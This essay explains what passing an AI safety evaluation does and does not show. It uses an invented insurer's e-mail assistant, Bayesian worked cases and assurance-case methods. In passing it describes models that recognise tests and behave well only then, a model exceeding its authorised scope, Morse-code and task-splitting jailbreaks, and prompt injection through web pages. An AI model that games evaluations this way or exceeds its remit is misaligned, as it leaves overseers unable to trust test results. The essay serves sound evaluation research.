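# When passing a safety evaluation supports the claim that a deployed AI system is safe

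## What a passed safety evaluation is and what it is asked to show

A safety evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could or would cause harm. Developers run these tests before they release a system, and often bring in outside testers. The *Issue Brief* on the subject from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual methods: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring; red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system to find its weak points; and controlled trials, in which one group of volunteers works with the AI and another works without it.

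A *pass* is a result that meets the testers' standard for safety. In some tests, a model passes by giving harmless answers to all, or nearly all, of a set of prompts. In others, such as tests of bioweapons skill, it passes by scoring low. Developers use these results to decide whether to release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The policies all include capability thresholds, above which a developer must add protections, and conditions for halting deployment. A result below the threshold therefore in effect permits the developer to release the model without those added protections. But the system people use often differs from the one the developer tested, so the result may not apply to it.

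### Ability, tendency and safeguards

The basic distinction in the field is between what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) give the example of a system that can write malicious code when directed to, but otherwise does not. A coding test would show that the system can write such code, but not whether it tends to do so undirected. They add a third property, control, which is whether safety measures still work when the AI itself acts to get around them. Developers also test their safeguards against human attackers.

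When testing for a dangerous capability, testers try to get the best performance they can from the model, because they want an upper limit on its ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing this before safeguards are added and using every available means of raising performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example. One threshold in the company's policy, CB-2, concerns whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit for work on new chemical and biological weapons. Experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. They generally used an earlier version without the usual trained refusals, so that refusals would not hide ability. The biologists' median rating was 2 (it "saves expert meaningful time"), and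 no expert gave a 4, the rating for help equal to a world-leading colleague's. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2. A lower threshold concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic treats the model as having that capability. In the tests for it, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 mark.

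When a model passes a capability evaluation, people conclude that nobody can get the tested kind of help from it, however they use it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) states the underlying premise that a model is unlikely to cause harm through a capability it never showed under test. If that premise holds, safeguards against that particular harm hardly matter, which makes this the most reassuring kind of pass. It is also hard to establish, because one success proves that a capability is present but, as Grey and Segerie point out, no number of failures proves it absent. Careful testers therefore hedge their findings. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) said it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

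In a propensity test, by contrast, the testers put the model in a situation where it could behave well or badly and count how often it does each. OpenAI built one after a security incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the scope of its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. When OpenAI announced Astra, it cited this result as one reason users could delegate tasks to the model with greater confidence. The fall from 48% to 0% is good evidence that the newer model behaves differently on tasks of that kind, but the advice to users covers more than the test did, because they will also delegate tasks unlike any in it.

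A capability score cannot replace a measurement of propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. Differences in propensity led systems with similar capabilities to perform differently, in predictable ways. Each property also affects measurements of the other. A model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may be more honest or may just know more, and Grey and Segerie warn against inferring greater honesty from greater knowledge.

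For safeguards, a pass means that attackers tried to get harmful help past the protections and failed. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, to attack the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.1. Its testers spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. According to Anthropic, they got no working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that defeats the safeguards across many tasks. In four sessions they did get an exploit, by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and using a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case these breaks matter little, but describing the result as a pass still depends largely on excluding exploits made with a second model.

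People take a safeguard pass to show that a developer may release a model even though it has dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the safeguards on Fable as the reason the company can offer it to everyone. OpenAI used the same reasoning for GPT-6 Astra, which it judged to have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own policy. At that level, a model with suitable tools and access can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI therefore had no capability pass to rely on, and it released the model in the belief that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". If an attacker gets round those safeguards, OpenAI has no finding that the model is incapable of the attack.

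### The parts of an AI system

A *model* is only the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The model takes in text and produces text. Most people use a *system*, which is the model together with everything around it. An operator usually adds a *system prompt*, instructions that come before every conversation ("answer questions about home insurance, and do not give legal advice"). *Tool access* lets the model take actions such as searching the web, running code or sending an e-mail. A *scaffold* is the software that breaks a job into steps, calls the model for each one and passes the output to a tool or back to the model. Many systems also have a memory, which keeps notes from earlier conversations, and filters that block certain requests or answers.

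An operator can change any of these without changing the weights. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of data, does change the weights, so it produces a different model even if the operator keeps the old name. A *configuration* is one exact combination of model version, scaffold, tools, instructions and safeguards.

Safety results can depend heavily on the system around a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards. In one test, Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests and measured how often its answers did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% through the programming interface with no system prompt, and 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt. The failure rate was therefore about eleven times higher through the interface (5.3% versus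 0.5%), a difference Anthropic attributes to the safety instructions in the prompt. Neither figure includes the further protections that run in production. A software firm that builds on the interface without a system prompt should not cite the claude.ai result for its own product, even though the model is the same.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put this dependence into a short notation:

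B = f(M, S, C)

In the formula B = f(M, S, C), B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the model's weights. S is the setup around the model, including the prompt, memory, document retrieval, user interface and tools. C is the context of use, including who the users are, what the task is and who oversees the work. The f means only that B depends on all three together; nobody can write down the function and compute it. Vishwarupe and colleagues use this notation to argue that a test of M alone cannot establish what B will be unless S and C stay fixed.

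Researchers cannot yet reliably determine B from the weights, which increases the need to test. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says that practically all useful assessments are behavioural at present, because understanding of what goes on inside models is too poor. Testers therefore fix M and S, choose a sample of situations from the range that C allows, and record what happens. Anthropic's harmful-request test covered a broad sample of topics, with 16 policy areas in seven languages, but each item was a single request with no conversation before it. (The company tested longer conversations separately.) *Safe for Whom?* (2025) finds that most safety evaluations also look at isolated prompts and responses, without the user or the setting. Testers can make the sample more like real use. OpenAI, for example, included challenging requests from production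 when it tested GPT-6 Astra.

Any claim about behavior beyond the sampled points is an inference, and it is sometimes wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a fault discovered only after release. A request in Morse code is one point in C that a test can easily omit. The tested M can also differ from the released one. METR dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September 2026, before Anthropic announced the finished model on 9 November, and elsewhere calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early".

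### An invented example: the insurer's e-mail assistant

Suppose an insurance company has an AI assistant that reads customers' e-mails and writes replies. Before release, testers sent it 520 adversarial prompts, each written to provoke a harmful answer, and it gave no harmful output. It had no web access or memory during the test. The company released it because of that result and then kept improving it.

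| Stage | Model (M) | Surroundings (S) | Context (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | original weights | system prompt; no web access, no memory | 520 adversarial prompts |
| Release | original weights | as in the test | real customers' e-mails |
| Browser | original weights | web access added | e-mails, and web pages by strangers |
| Memory | original weights | web access and memory | the same, with exchanges that run over weeks |
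| Fine-tuning | new weights, trained on company letters | web access and memory | the same |

On the day of release, only the context has changed since the system passed its evaluation. The change looks mild, because most customers write about burst pipes and aren't trying to provoke anything. At that point, the pass is decent evidence of how the system will handle harmful requests that resemble the testers' own.

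The assistant is then given a browser. A stranger can now plant instructions in a web page that the assistant opens, for example to check a repair price. The test provides no evidence about how the assistant handles such pages, because all 520 prompts reached it as messages to answer. The test still bears on harmful requests by e-mail, though less directly, because the replies may now draw on material from the web.

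Once the assistant has memory, a customer can spread a harmful request over ten harmless-looking e-mails, and details from one customer's file might turn up in a reply to another. The testers sent their prompts one at a time to an assistant without memory, so they could not have seen either failure. Fine-tuning also replaced the weights that passed. The 520 answers came from the earlier model, so they don't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests after training on the company's letters, which are presumably innocuous.

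Nobody has found a mistake in the test at any of these stages, and the assistant still gave 520 harmless answers out of 520. But this result becomes weaker support for the claim that the assistant is safe. Philosophers call support that can weaken in this way non-monotonic.

Real products also change like this. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and the company's existing agent capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests when a model is fine-tuned further, given a new tool, or made part of a broader system. The insurer's changes give it reason to retest more than once.

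Whoever judges the insurer's pass, inside the company or at its regulator, can start by working out how new information, such as the arrival of the browser, can cancel support that the test did give. The next step is to work out what the unspoken condition "other things being equal" covers in a claim like "the assistant is safe". The judge can then write down what the test covered and what would void the result, and calculate how much 520 clean answers should raise anyone's confidence. That figure means little unless behaviour in the test predicts behaviour in use, so the judge has to check this before considering changes to the model through fine-tuning and to the tools, scaffolds and prompts around it. Finally, the judge has to review the rules on when to test again, both those that AI laboratories set for themselves and those that regulators and government testers apply, before saying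 what the pass still supports.

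## How further information can cancel the support a pass gives

New information cannot weaken a deductive argument the way the addition of a browser weakened the support from the insurer's pass. Suppose that every assistant the insurer released after March has a spam filter, and that this one was released in June. It follows that this assistant has a spam filter, and this still follows if we add that it has a browser, a memory and a new name. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the premises. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a conclusion that follows deductively from a set of premises also follows from every larger set that contains them.

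No evaluation entails safety in this way, because 520 harmless answers are consistent with a harmful answer to the next prompt. At best the answers confirm the claim of safety, which means that they support it without proving it. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, separate two senses of the word. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H *incrementally* if it makes H more probable than it was:

P(H | E) > P(H)

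Here P(H) is the probability of H, and P(H | E) is its probability given E. Evidence E confirms H *absolutely* if the total evidence for H, including E, exceeds some threshold. A positive test for AIDS makes it more likely that a patient has AIDS, but a false positive may still be the more likely explanation. Similarly, passing an evaluation can make it more likely that a model is safe and still leave that probability well below what anyone would want before a release.

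Support in both senses depends on what else the person judging the claim knows. Hájek and Joyce retell a case from the statistician I. J. Good, in which someone draws a bird at random from a population of 1,000. Either 950 of the birds are ravens and 949 of those are black, or only 10 are ravens and all 10 are black. The bird turns out to be a black raven. This lowers the probability that all the ravens are black, although it fits that claim, because drawing a black raven is about 95 times as likely if one raven is not black (949 chances in 1,000, against 10). Philosophers therefore require anyone who judges a claim to use their *total evidence*, meaning everything relevant that they know. A developer who has a pass, and also has logs with signs that something may have gone wrong in the test, cannot cite the pass and leave out the logs.

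### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls an argument defeasible if new information can force someone to give up its conclusion without giving up its premises. Information that does this is a *defeater*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white, then travels to Australia and sees a black one. They have to give up the conclusion, even though it is still true that all the earlier swans were white.

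An *undercutting* defeater removes the support that evidence gives a conclusion. In the usual example, an object looks red, which is a good reason to believe it is red until the observer learns that red lamps are shining on it. Red lamps can make white things look red, so the object's look no longer supports the belief. But red things also look red under red lamps, so the observer has no new reason to think the object is some other colour, and should go back to whatever they believed before looking.

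Both kinds of defeater can cancel the support that the insurer's pass gives. If the assistant answers a customer's e-mail with working instructions for faking a burglary, that reply is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the claim that the assistant gives no harmful answers is false, however carefully the testers worked. An undercutting defeater would arise if nobody had seen a harmful reply, but an engineer found that the connection had failed during the test and that the scoring program had counted 520 blank replies as harmless. The assistant would still have given no harmful output in the test, but so would any other assistant, so the result is no reason to think that this one is safe. It is no reason to think it dangerous either, so the insurer has only the evidence it had before the test.

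A defeater can itself be defeated. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist named Herbert reports that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom the listener trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's report and so restores the original conclusion. Likewise, if the burglary reply turns out to be a forgery, the 520 answers again provide as much support as they did before.

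### A worked case: the model recognised the test

Some information rebuts and undercuts at once, which is easiest to see with numbers. A model may recognise that it is under test, as current models often seem to, and behave well for that reason. Suppose that a tester starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model is safe. A safe model passes with probability 0.95, whether or not it recognises the test (the missing 0.05 covers accidents such as grading errors). An unsafe model passes with probability 0.10 if it takes the test for ordinary use. If it recognises the test, it behaves as a safe model would and passes with probability 0.95. Recognition has probability 0.1 for a safe model and 0.2 for an unsafe one. The figures are only illustrative. Among 2,000 such models, these are the numbers to expect:

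| | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recognise the test and pass | 95 | 190 |
| Do not recognise the test and pass | 855 | 80 |
| All that pass | 950 | 270 |

Of the 1,220 models that pass, 950 are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety from 0.5 to about 0.78. The same sum in probabilities is:

P(safe | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.78

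The 0.27 is the overall chance that an unsafe model passes, which is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10.

Now the tester learns, perhaps from the model's written reasoning, that this model recognised the test. Only the 285 models that recognised it and passed are still relevant, and 95 of those are safe. Although the pass still stands, the probability that the model is safe drops to about 0.33, which is lower than before the test.

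The drop has two causes. Among models that recognise the test, safe and unsafe ones pass equally often, so passing is no evidence of safety. This undercutting effect alone would return the probability that the model is safe to 0.5. Recognition is also twice as common among unsafe models, so it is itself evidence against safety, and this rebuttal lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.33.

Undercutting occurs alone when safe and unsafe models are equally likely to recognise the test, say with probability 0.1. An unsafe model then passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.185, and a pass raises the probability of safety to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.185), or about 0.84. Learning that the model recognised the test returns that probability to 0.5. The pass no longer supports safety, just as the red look gave no support under the lamps. If unsafe models recognise tests more often than safe ones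 do, recognition also counts against the model. A model with something to hide benefits from recognising tests, but a model may also recognise them just because it is more capable.

A pass still has value as evidence before the tester checks whether the model recognised the test, because the figure of 0.78 already allows for that possibility. If the tester checks and finds that the model did not recognise the test, the probability rises to about 0.91 (855 of 935 models). A tester who can check should do so before citing the pass and, by the principle of total evidence, must then use the resulting probability.

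### A worked case: the system changed after the test

After the insurer adds a browser, the 520 answers are still equally good evidence that the assistant is safe without one. To conclude from them that the assistant is safe with the browser, the insurer needs the linking premise that a system which was safe before the change is still safe after it. People sometimes say that a result "no longer holds" after an update, which wrongly suggests a fault in the test.

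The linking premise is rarely certain, so it needs a probability as well:

P(new safe) = P(old safe) × a + P(old unsafe) × b

Here a is the chance that a safe system stays safe through the change, and b is the chance that the change makes an unsafe system safe. Adding a browser will seldom make an unsafe system safe, though adding a filter might. The formula assumes that the old test is evidence about the new system only through what it shows about the safety of the old one. If the probability that the old system is safe is 0.84, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, then the probability that the new system is safe is 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1, or about 0.77. If a is 0.6 instead, it is about 0.52.

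More testing of the old system can do little about this. Even if the insurer could prove that the old assistant was safe, the probability that the new one is safe would be 0.6, because it cannot exceed a. The old pass still gives some support, since without it (at a starting probability of 0.5) that probability would be only 0.35. The amount of support depends on the gap between a and b. If a change is so thorough that the new system is equally likely to be safe whether or not the old one was, a and b are equal and the pass gives no support.

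People can easily assume a high value of a without noticing. Pollock describes a person who stands between two clock towers, reads 2:45 on one, turns round, reads 2:45 on the other and reports that the clocks agree. The person has assumed that the first clock did not jump during the turn. Pollock argues that nobody could form a coherent picture of the world without presuming that most things stay as they were, and calls this principle temporal projection. But the presumption can be overturned by further information, and the insurer has good reason to suspend it when its own engineers have just changed the system.

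The old result cannot supply the linking premise either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) discusses Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "blite" things, which are black if examined before a certain date and white otherwise. Every black raven examined before that date fits "all ravens are blite" as well as it fits "all ravens are black". In the same way, the 520 answers fit "the assistant is harmless" and "the assistant is harmless until it gets a browser" equally well. As the entry notes, water is in one state below 0 degrees and in another above it, so the second hypothesis can't be dismissed as contrived just because it includes a change. Evidence for the linking premise has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of similar assistants before and after they gained browsers.

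### Whether probability theory is enough

Both cases used only ordinary probability theory, which suggests that the theory already captures non-monotonic support. Hájek and Joyce handle the ravens in the same way, and they stress that extra information can change the probability of a hypothesis in almost any way, depending on the background. In probabilistic terms, a rebutting defeater lowers the probability of the claim by itself, and a fully undercutting defeater makes the evidence equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

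Others have built *defeasible logics*, formal systems in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion. One reason is that people have to accept or reject claims as well as assign them probabilities, and accepting every highly probable claim is an awkward rule. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose. Someone who follows the rule will believe that each ticket will lose and also that one of them will win. Under Pollock's rules, the arguments that each ticket will lose defeat one another, which leaves only the conclusion that each ticket is very unlikely to win. A probabilist can reply that the person should have kept to the probabilities.

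Possibilities that nobody included in the calculation are harder for a probabilist to handle. If the testers had never considered that a model might recognise the test, they would have given an unsafe model a 0.10 chance of passing and put the probability that a passing model is safe at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. When a colleague mentions that models can recognise tests, they should lower this to 0.78. The rule for updating on evidence does not produce this change, because their calculation did not include recognition, so they have to build a new one. A defeasible rule such as "a model that passes is normally safe" allows for exceptions that nobody has yet imagined.

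Such rules also have drawbacks. In their simple form they don't measure how much support remains after a partial defeat, and their inventors disagree about what follows from them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, report the complaint that Pollock's system rests on ad hoc intuitions, and note that a rival approach gives intuitively wrong answers in some cases. For a safety evaluation, probability seems the better tool once the possible defeaters are known and somebody can put rough numbers on them, though those numbers may be poor. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that researchers have only weak prior probabilities for how language models solve tasks and poorly understand side factors such as sensitivity to prompt format, so the same behaviour often fits several explanations. Neither probability theory nor a defeasible logic will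 identify a defeater that nobody has thought of.

### How engineers search for defeaters

Engineers who work on safety-critical systems do that search as part of their job. They usually write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some required property. If the property is safety, they call it a *safety case*. One way to build it is *eliminative argumentation*, which starts from the reasons to doubt the claim and tries to remove them one at a time. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) traces the idea to the philosopher Francis Bacon. On this view, a successful test is meaningful only when someone can name the doubt it removes.

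Their example is a medical device and the claim that its keypad markings are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that contain no user errors. Goodenough and his co-authors look for counter-examples to the claim, for reasons why the evidence may be invalid (they call these *undermining* defeaters) and for conditions under which the conclusion would not follow from the evidence. They end up with six basic doubts:

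- The reviewed design is not the current design.
- The review process was deficient.
- Someone recorded the logs inaccurately.
- There were too few user trials.
- The users were atypical.
- The conditions of use were atypical.

They treat the first four as eliminated and write their confidence as 4|6, "four out of six", which they insist is not a fraction. An AI evaluator could use almost the same list. For example, the insurer's fine-tuning means that the reviewed design is not the current one, and adversarial testers are certainly atypical users of an insurance assistant.

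BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes the method's use at a company that makes operating systems for cars and other machines. The engineer who writes the case is asked to record every doubt and to argue that the system is *unsafe*. People tend to find evidence for whatever they set out to show, so arguing this side helps to expose faults.

Bloomfield and Rushby add a standard for when the search may stop. In their method, Assurance 2.0, a case must justify *indefeasible confidence*, meaning confidence that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how the method tracks doubts. The case is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to the part it affects, and the software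 marks the affected claim, and every claim that rests on it, as unsupported. It does not mark them false, because a gap in the argument for safety does not prove that the system is dangerous. The team must then refute the doubt or, if the doubt proves right, repair the argument or the system. If the problem is small enough, the team can instead accept it as a *residual doubt* and record its reasons. Assurance 2.0 does not use defeasible logics, because they are designed for drawing conclusions while objections stand, and an Assurance 2.0 team is supposed to deal with the objections before it concludes anything.

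Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby give an upper limit for the chance that the main claim C is false:

P(C is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

Deductiveness doubts concern gaps in the argument, such as the possibility of a third fault in a system built to survive two. Evidential doubts concern the evidence, and interior doubts concern whether a step that looks sound applies in this case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 minor doubts of one kind might be acceptable, but not 100.

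Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) keeps the strict rule that the main claim has no support until the team has dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Because safety teams are short of time, it also proposes a way to decide which defeaters to tackle first. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They drew on a Google DeepMind safety case and a review of it. Their challenges to the company's case include growth in the agent's capability during the period the claim covers, and code already in shipped products. The analysis led them to revise the system and the decision as well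 as the argument.

The upper limit above holds only if the team has identified all the residual doubts. A team can refute only the doubts that somebody raises, and nobody can count the ones that no one has thought of. For example, a team that left Morse code off its list of doubts would have missed the bomb-making fault.

Counting the known doubts is risky as well. In a NASA report, *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) compares two doubts about a software test. The testers may have used the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while someone was typing it. Each counts as one doubt, although the first is a serious worry and the second is close to absurd. An analyst can also get "one out of two" or "three out of four" for the same uncertainty by dividing it up differently. Graydon knew of no published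 study showing that such counts do more good than harm.

Goodenough and his co-authors concede that people can always think of further doubts, and that newcomers find this disturbing. They reply that every safety case is open to revision when new information turns up, and that at some point engineers decide they have resolved enough doubts. They say their method at least lets others review this decision. They care less about the score than about which doubts remain. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that no one can know that a list of hazards is complete, but they say a team can state that it knows of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

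That honest reply makes the standard only as good as the knowledge of the people who apply it. "We know of no circumstances" means much more when engineers have studied the failures of similar machines for decades than it does for a new AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves suspect that it may be infeasible to find reasons to trust a machine-learning system after the fact, because it lacks the kind of design that could provide them.

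The objection is weaker against doubts that come from a known change. The insurer knows that it added a browser and that the tested assistant had none, so it doesn't have to imagine a difference. Under the strict rule, the claim that the present assistant is safe has no support until someone refutes that doubt or accepts it as small. The calculation with the linking premise is more lenient and would still leave the claim at 0.77 or 0.52, but only if the insurer can defend its value for a.

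## What "other things being equal" means in a safety claim

The insurer can't defend a value for a, the chance that a safe system stays safe through a change, without knowing which changes matter. People who cite a pass usually don't say which ones do. When they say that the assistant is safe, they mean that it is safe other things being equal (*ceteris paribus*), or as long as nothing relevant changes.

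The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the phrase mainly through economics. William Petty, probably the first to use it in an English publication, wrote in 1662 that if new mines yielded two ounces of silver for the labour that used to yield one, corn at ten shillings a bushel would be as cheap as it had been at five, "caeteris paribus". Philosophers began to argue about such clauses in earnest in the 1980s, because most generalisations outside physics seem to need one. For example, a lack of vitamin C does not always cause scurvy and a rise in demand does not always raise prices, but people still use both generalisations to explain and predict. These philosophers were writing about scientific laws, so applying their ideas to the insurer's assistant goes beyond what they argued.

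### Kinds of clause

In *Ceteris paribus laws* (2002), Gerhard Schurz distinguishes comparative "other things being equal" clauses from exclusive ones. A *comparative* clause requires other factors to stay constant. For example, a rise in a driver's blood alcohol makes an accident more likely, if the two cases differ only in the alcohol and its effects. An *exclusive* clause requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, a planet moves in an ellipse only if no other planet pulls on it, because even a constant pull would distort the ellipse. Nancy Cartwright suggests reading this kind of clause as "other things being right". Some claims need both clauses. A rise in demand raises prices only if supply stays constant and no government rule holds prices down.

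Testers can check a comparative claim without listing the other factors. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the safety instructions in its system prompt make harmful replies rarer. It can randomly assign each adversarial prompt to the assistant with or without those instructions, then compare the failure rates. Random assignment balances the other factors, apart from chance differences. Strictly, the result holds only for prompts like the ones in the sample.

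A pass is a different sort of result, because the evaluation measures one system against a standard. If the insurer's claim held only while everything else stayed constant, it would stop applying on the day of release, when customers replace the testers. The insurer presumably means "other things being equal" in the exclusive sense, which allows things to change as long as nothing makes the assistant harmful.

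Exclusive clauses can be definite or indefinite. A *definite* clause lists what it excludes. For example, a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature unless someone is hammering on one end, a rigid case encloses the bar, and so on. The philosopher Marc Lange once argued that nobody could complete this list. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that a physicist can complete it by saying that there are no external stresses on the bar's boundary. They call a clause "lazy" if the speaker could replace it with a known condition like this one. The clause in "birds can fly, ceteris paribus" is *indefinite* because any finite list of exceptions, such as broken wings, will leave some out.

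The clause "original weights, no web access, no memory" is definite, while "unless something unusual happens" is indefinite. The physicist's phrase works because mechanics has a general term, stress, for everything that could push or pull on the bar. Nobody has a comparable theory of what can make a language model give harmful advice, so the insurer can list the factors it knows about but cannot show that the list is complete.

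### False or empty

In 1993 Lange stated the central problem as a dilemma and attributed it to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, illustrate it with the law of demand. If the law means that prices always rise when demand rises and supply stays constant, it is false, because of natural disasters, outbreaks of irrational behaviour and sellers who don't know about the demand. If it means that prices rise unless something interferes, it threatens to say only that prices will rise unless they don't. (Earman and Roberts argue that Hempel had a different problem in mind, about the conditions for applying a theory to a particular case.)

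The same dilemma applies to the claim "this assistant gives no harmful advice". Read strictly, it is false if even one customer gets one harmful reply, which will probably happen given enough e-mails, some from people trying to cause trouble. So the insurer adds "unless something interferes". A customer then receives advice on faking a burglary, and the insurer says that the customer's odd wording interfered. It blames the next failure on a web page, and the one after that on an unusually long exchange. If every failure counts as interference, no reply could show that the claim is wrong, so the claim gives customers no assurance.

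*Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002) describes a runner who makes this kind of excuse. The runner claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, ceteris paribus, but fails while healthy and on a good track, and blames the race being on the third Sunday in March. Lange thinks an open-ended clause can still have a definite meaning if people share enough background knowledge. For example, chemists can say that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions unless it is "like ruby", in which chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random. They can then give reasons for counting olivine as like ruby without first checking whether its proportions vary.

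By this standard, the insurer must be able to tell whether an e-mail is of an excluded kind before anyone sees the reply. Earman and Roberts worry that a scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference to fit new results. Lange answers that people can reinterpret explicit terms just as quietly. But evaluators know much less about why models fail than chemists know about why compounds vary.

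### Explaining each exception

Jerry Fodor defended exclusive clauses in psychology. People generally do what they believe will get them what they want, but a brain injury, for instance, can prevent this. Psychology may lack terms for some of these exceptions, though neurology or a more basic science might have them. Fodor called the missing condition a *completer*. Together with the physical state that underlies the want and the belief, it guarantees the action, though neither does so alone. This account is attractive because the existence of a completer lets a psychologist rely on a generalisation without being able to list its exceptions.

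Completers are either too easy to find or don't exist. Stephen Schiffer objected that the same mental state can take many physical forms, some of which will probably have no completer. Fodor then allowed exceptions for states that appear in enough other laws, but a critic pointed out that "thirsty people eat salt" would now count as a law.

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compare a ceteris paribus clause to a cheque, because whoever asserts the law promises to explain every exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. This requirement rules out the runner's excuses, but it also allows absurd laws, such as Earman and Roberts's example "ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". Every sphere that doesn't conduct has a molecular structure that explains why, and that structure also explains other things about the sphere. The promise is therefore kept in every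 case, although being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

Under this standard, an evaluator would have to investigate every harmful reply and find evidence of its cause beyond the reply itself. If the insurer blames hidden text on a web page, its logs should contain that text, and the assistant should reply harmlessly when engineers repeat the request without it. Any incident review should require this much. But the insurer could explain a thousand harmful replies this way, each after the harm was done, and the assistant could still be dangerous.

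According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schurz showed that the standard also assumes that every exception has a deterministic cause. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same e-mail can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next, with no interfering factor to explain the difference.

### Tendencies and normal conditions

John Stuart Mill held that the real law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall. A balloon is no exception, because it has this tendency even while the air holds it up. Cartwright built on this idea, arguing that if a factor carries a fixed capacity from one situation to another, an experiment that isolates it can reveal something about situations in which many influences mix. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, likewise uses dispositions to explain how such laws can be true. Dispositions also help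 with a problem Lipton describes in *All Else Being Equal*. No planet actually moves in an ellipse, because other planets pull on it, so the law of ellipses seems to have no instances. But a planet can have a disposition to move in an ellipse that it never fully displays.

On this view, the insurer's pass is evidence that the assistant tends to decline harmful requests, and the assistant may keep this tendency when it gets a browser. Earman and Roberts object that a tendency can be present without being strong enough to determine what happens. Physicists can answer this objection in some cases because they have a rule for adding forces, which lets them work out how a particle will move from the gravitational and electrical forces on it. An evaluator would need a similar rule for how the assistant's tendency to decline harmful requests combines with its tendency to follow instructions, which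 may now come from a web page. No such rule exists, so the evaluator has to test the assistant with its browser. The view must also specify what triggers the tendency and what blocks it, which brings back the original problem of listing the disturbing factors.

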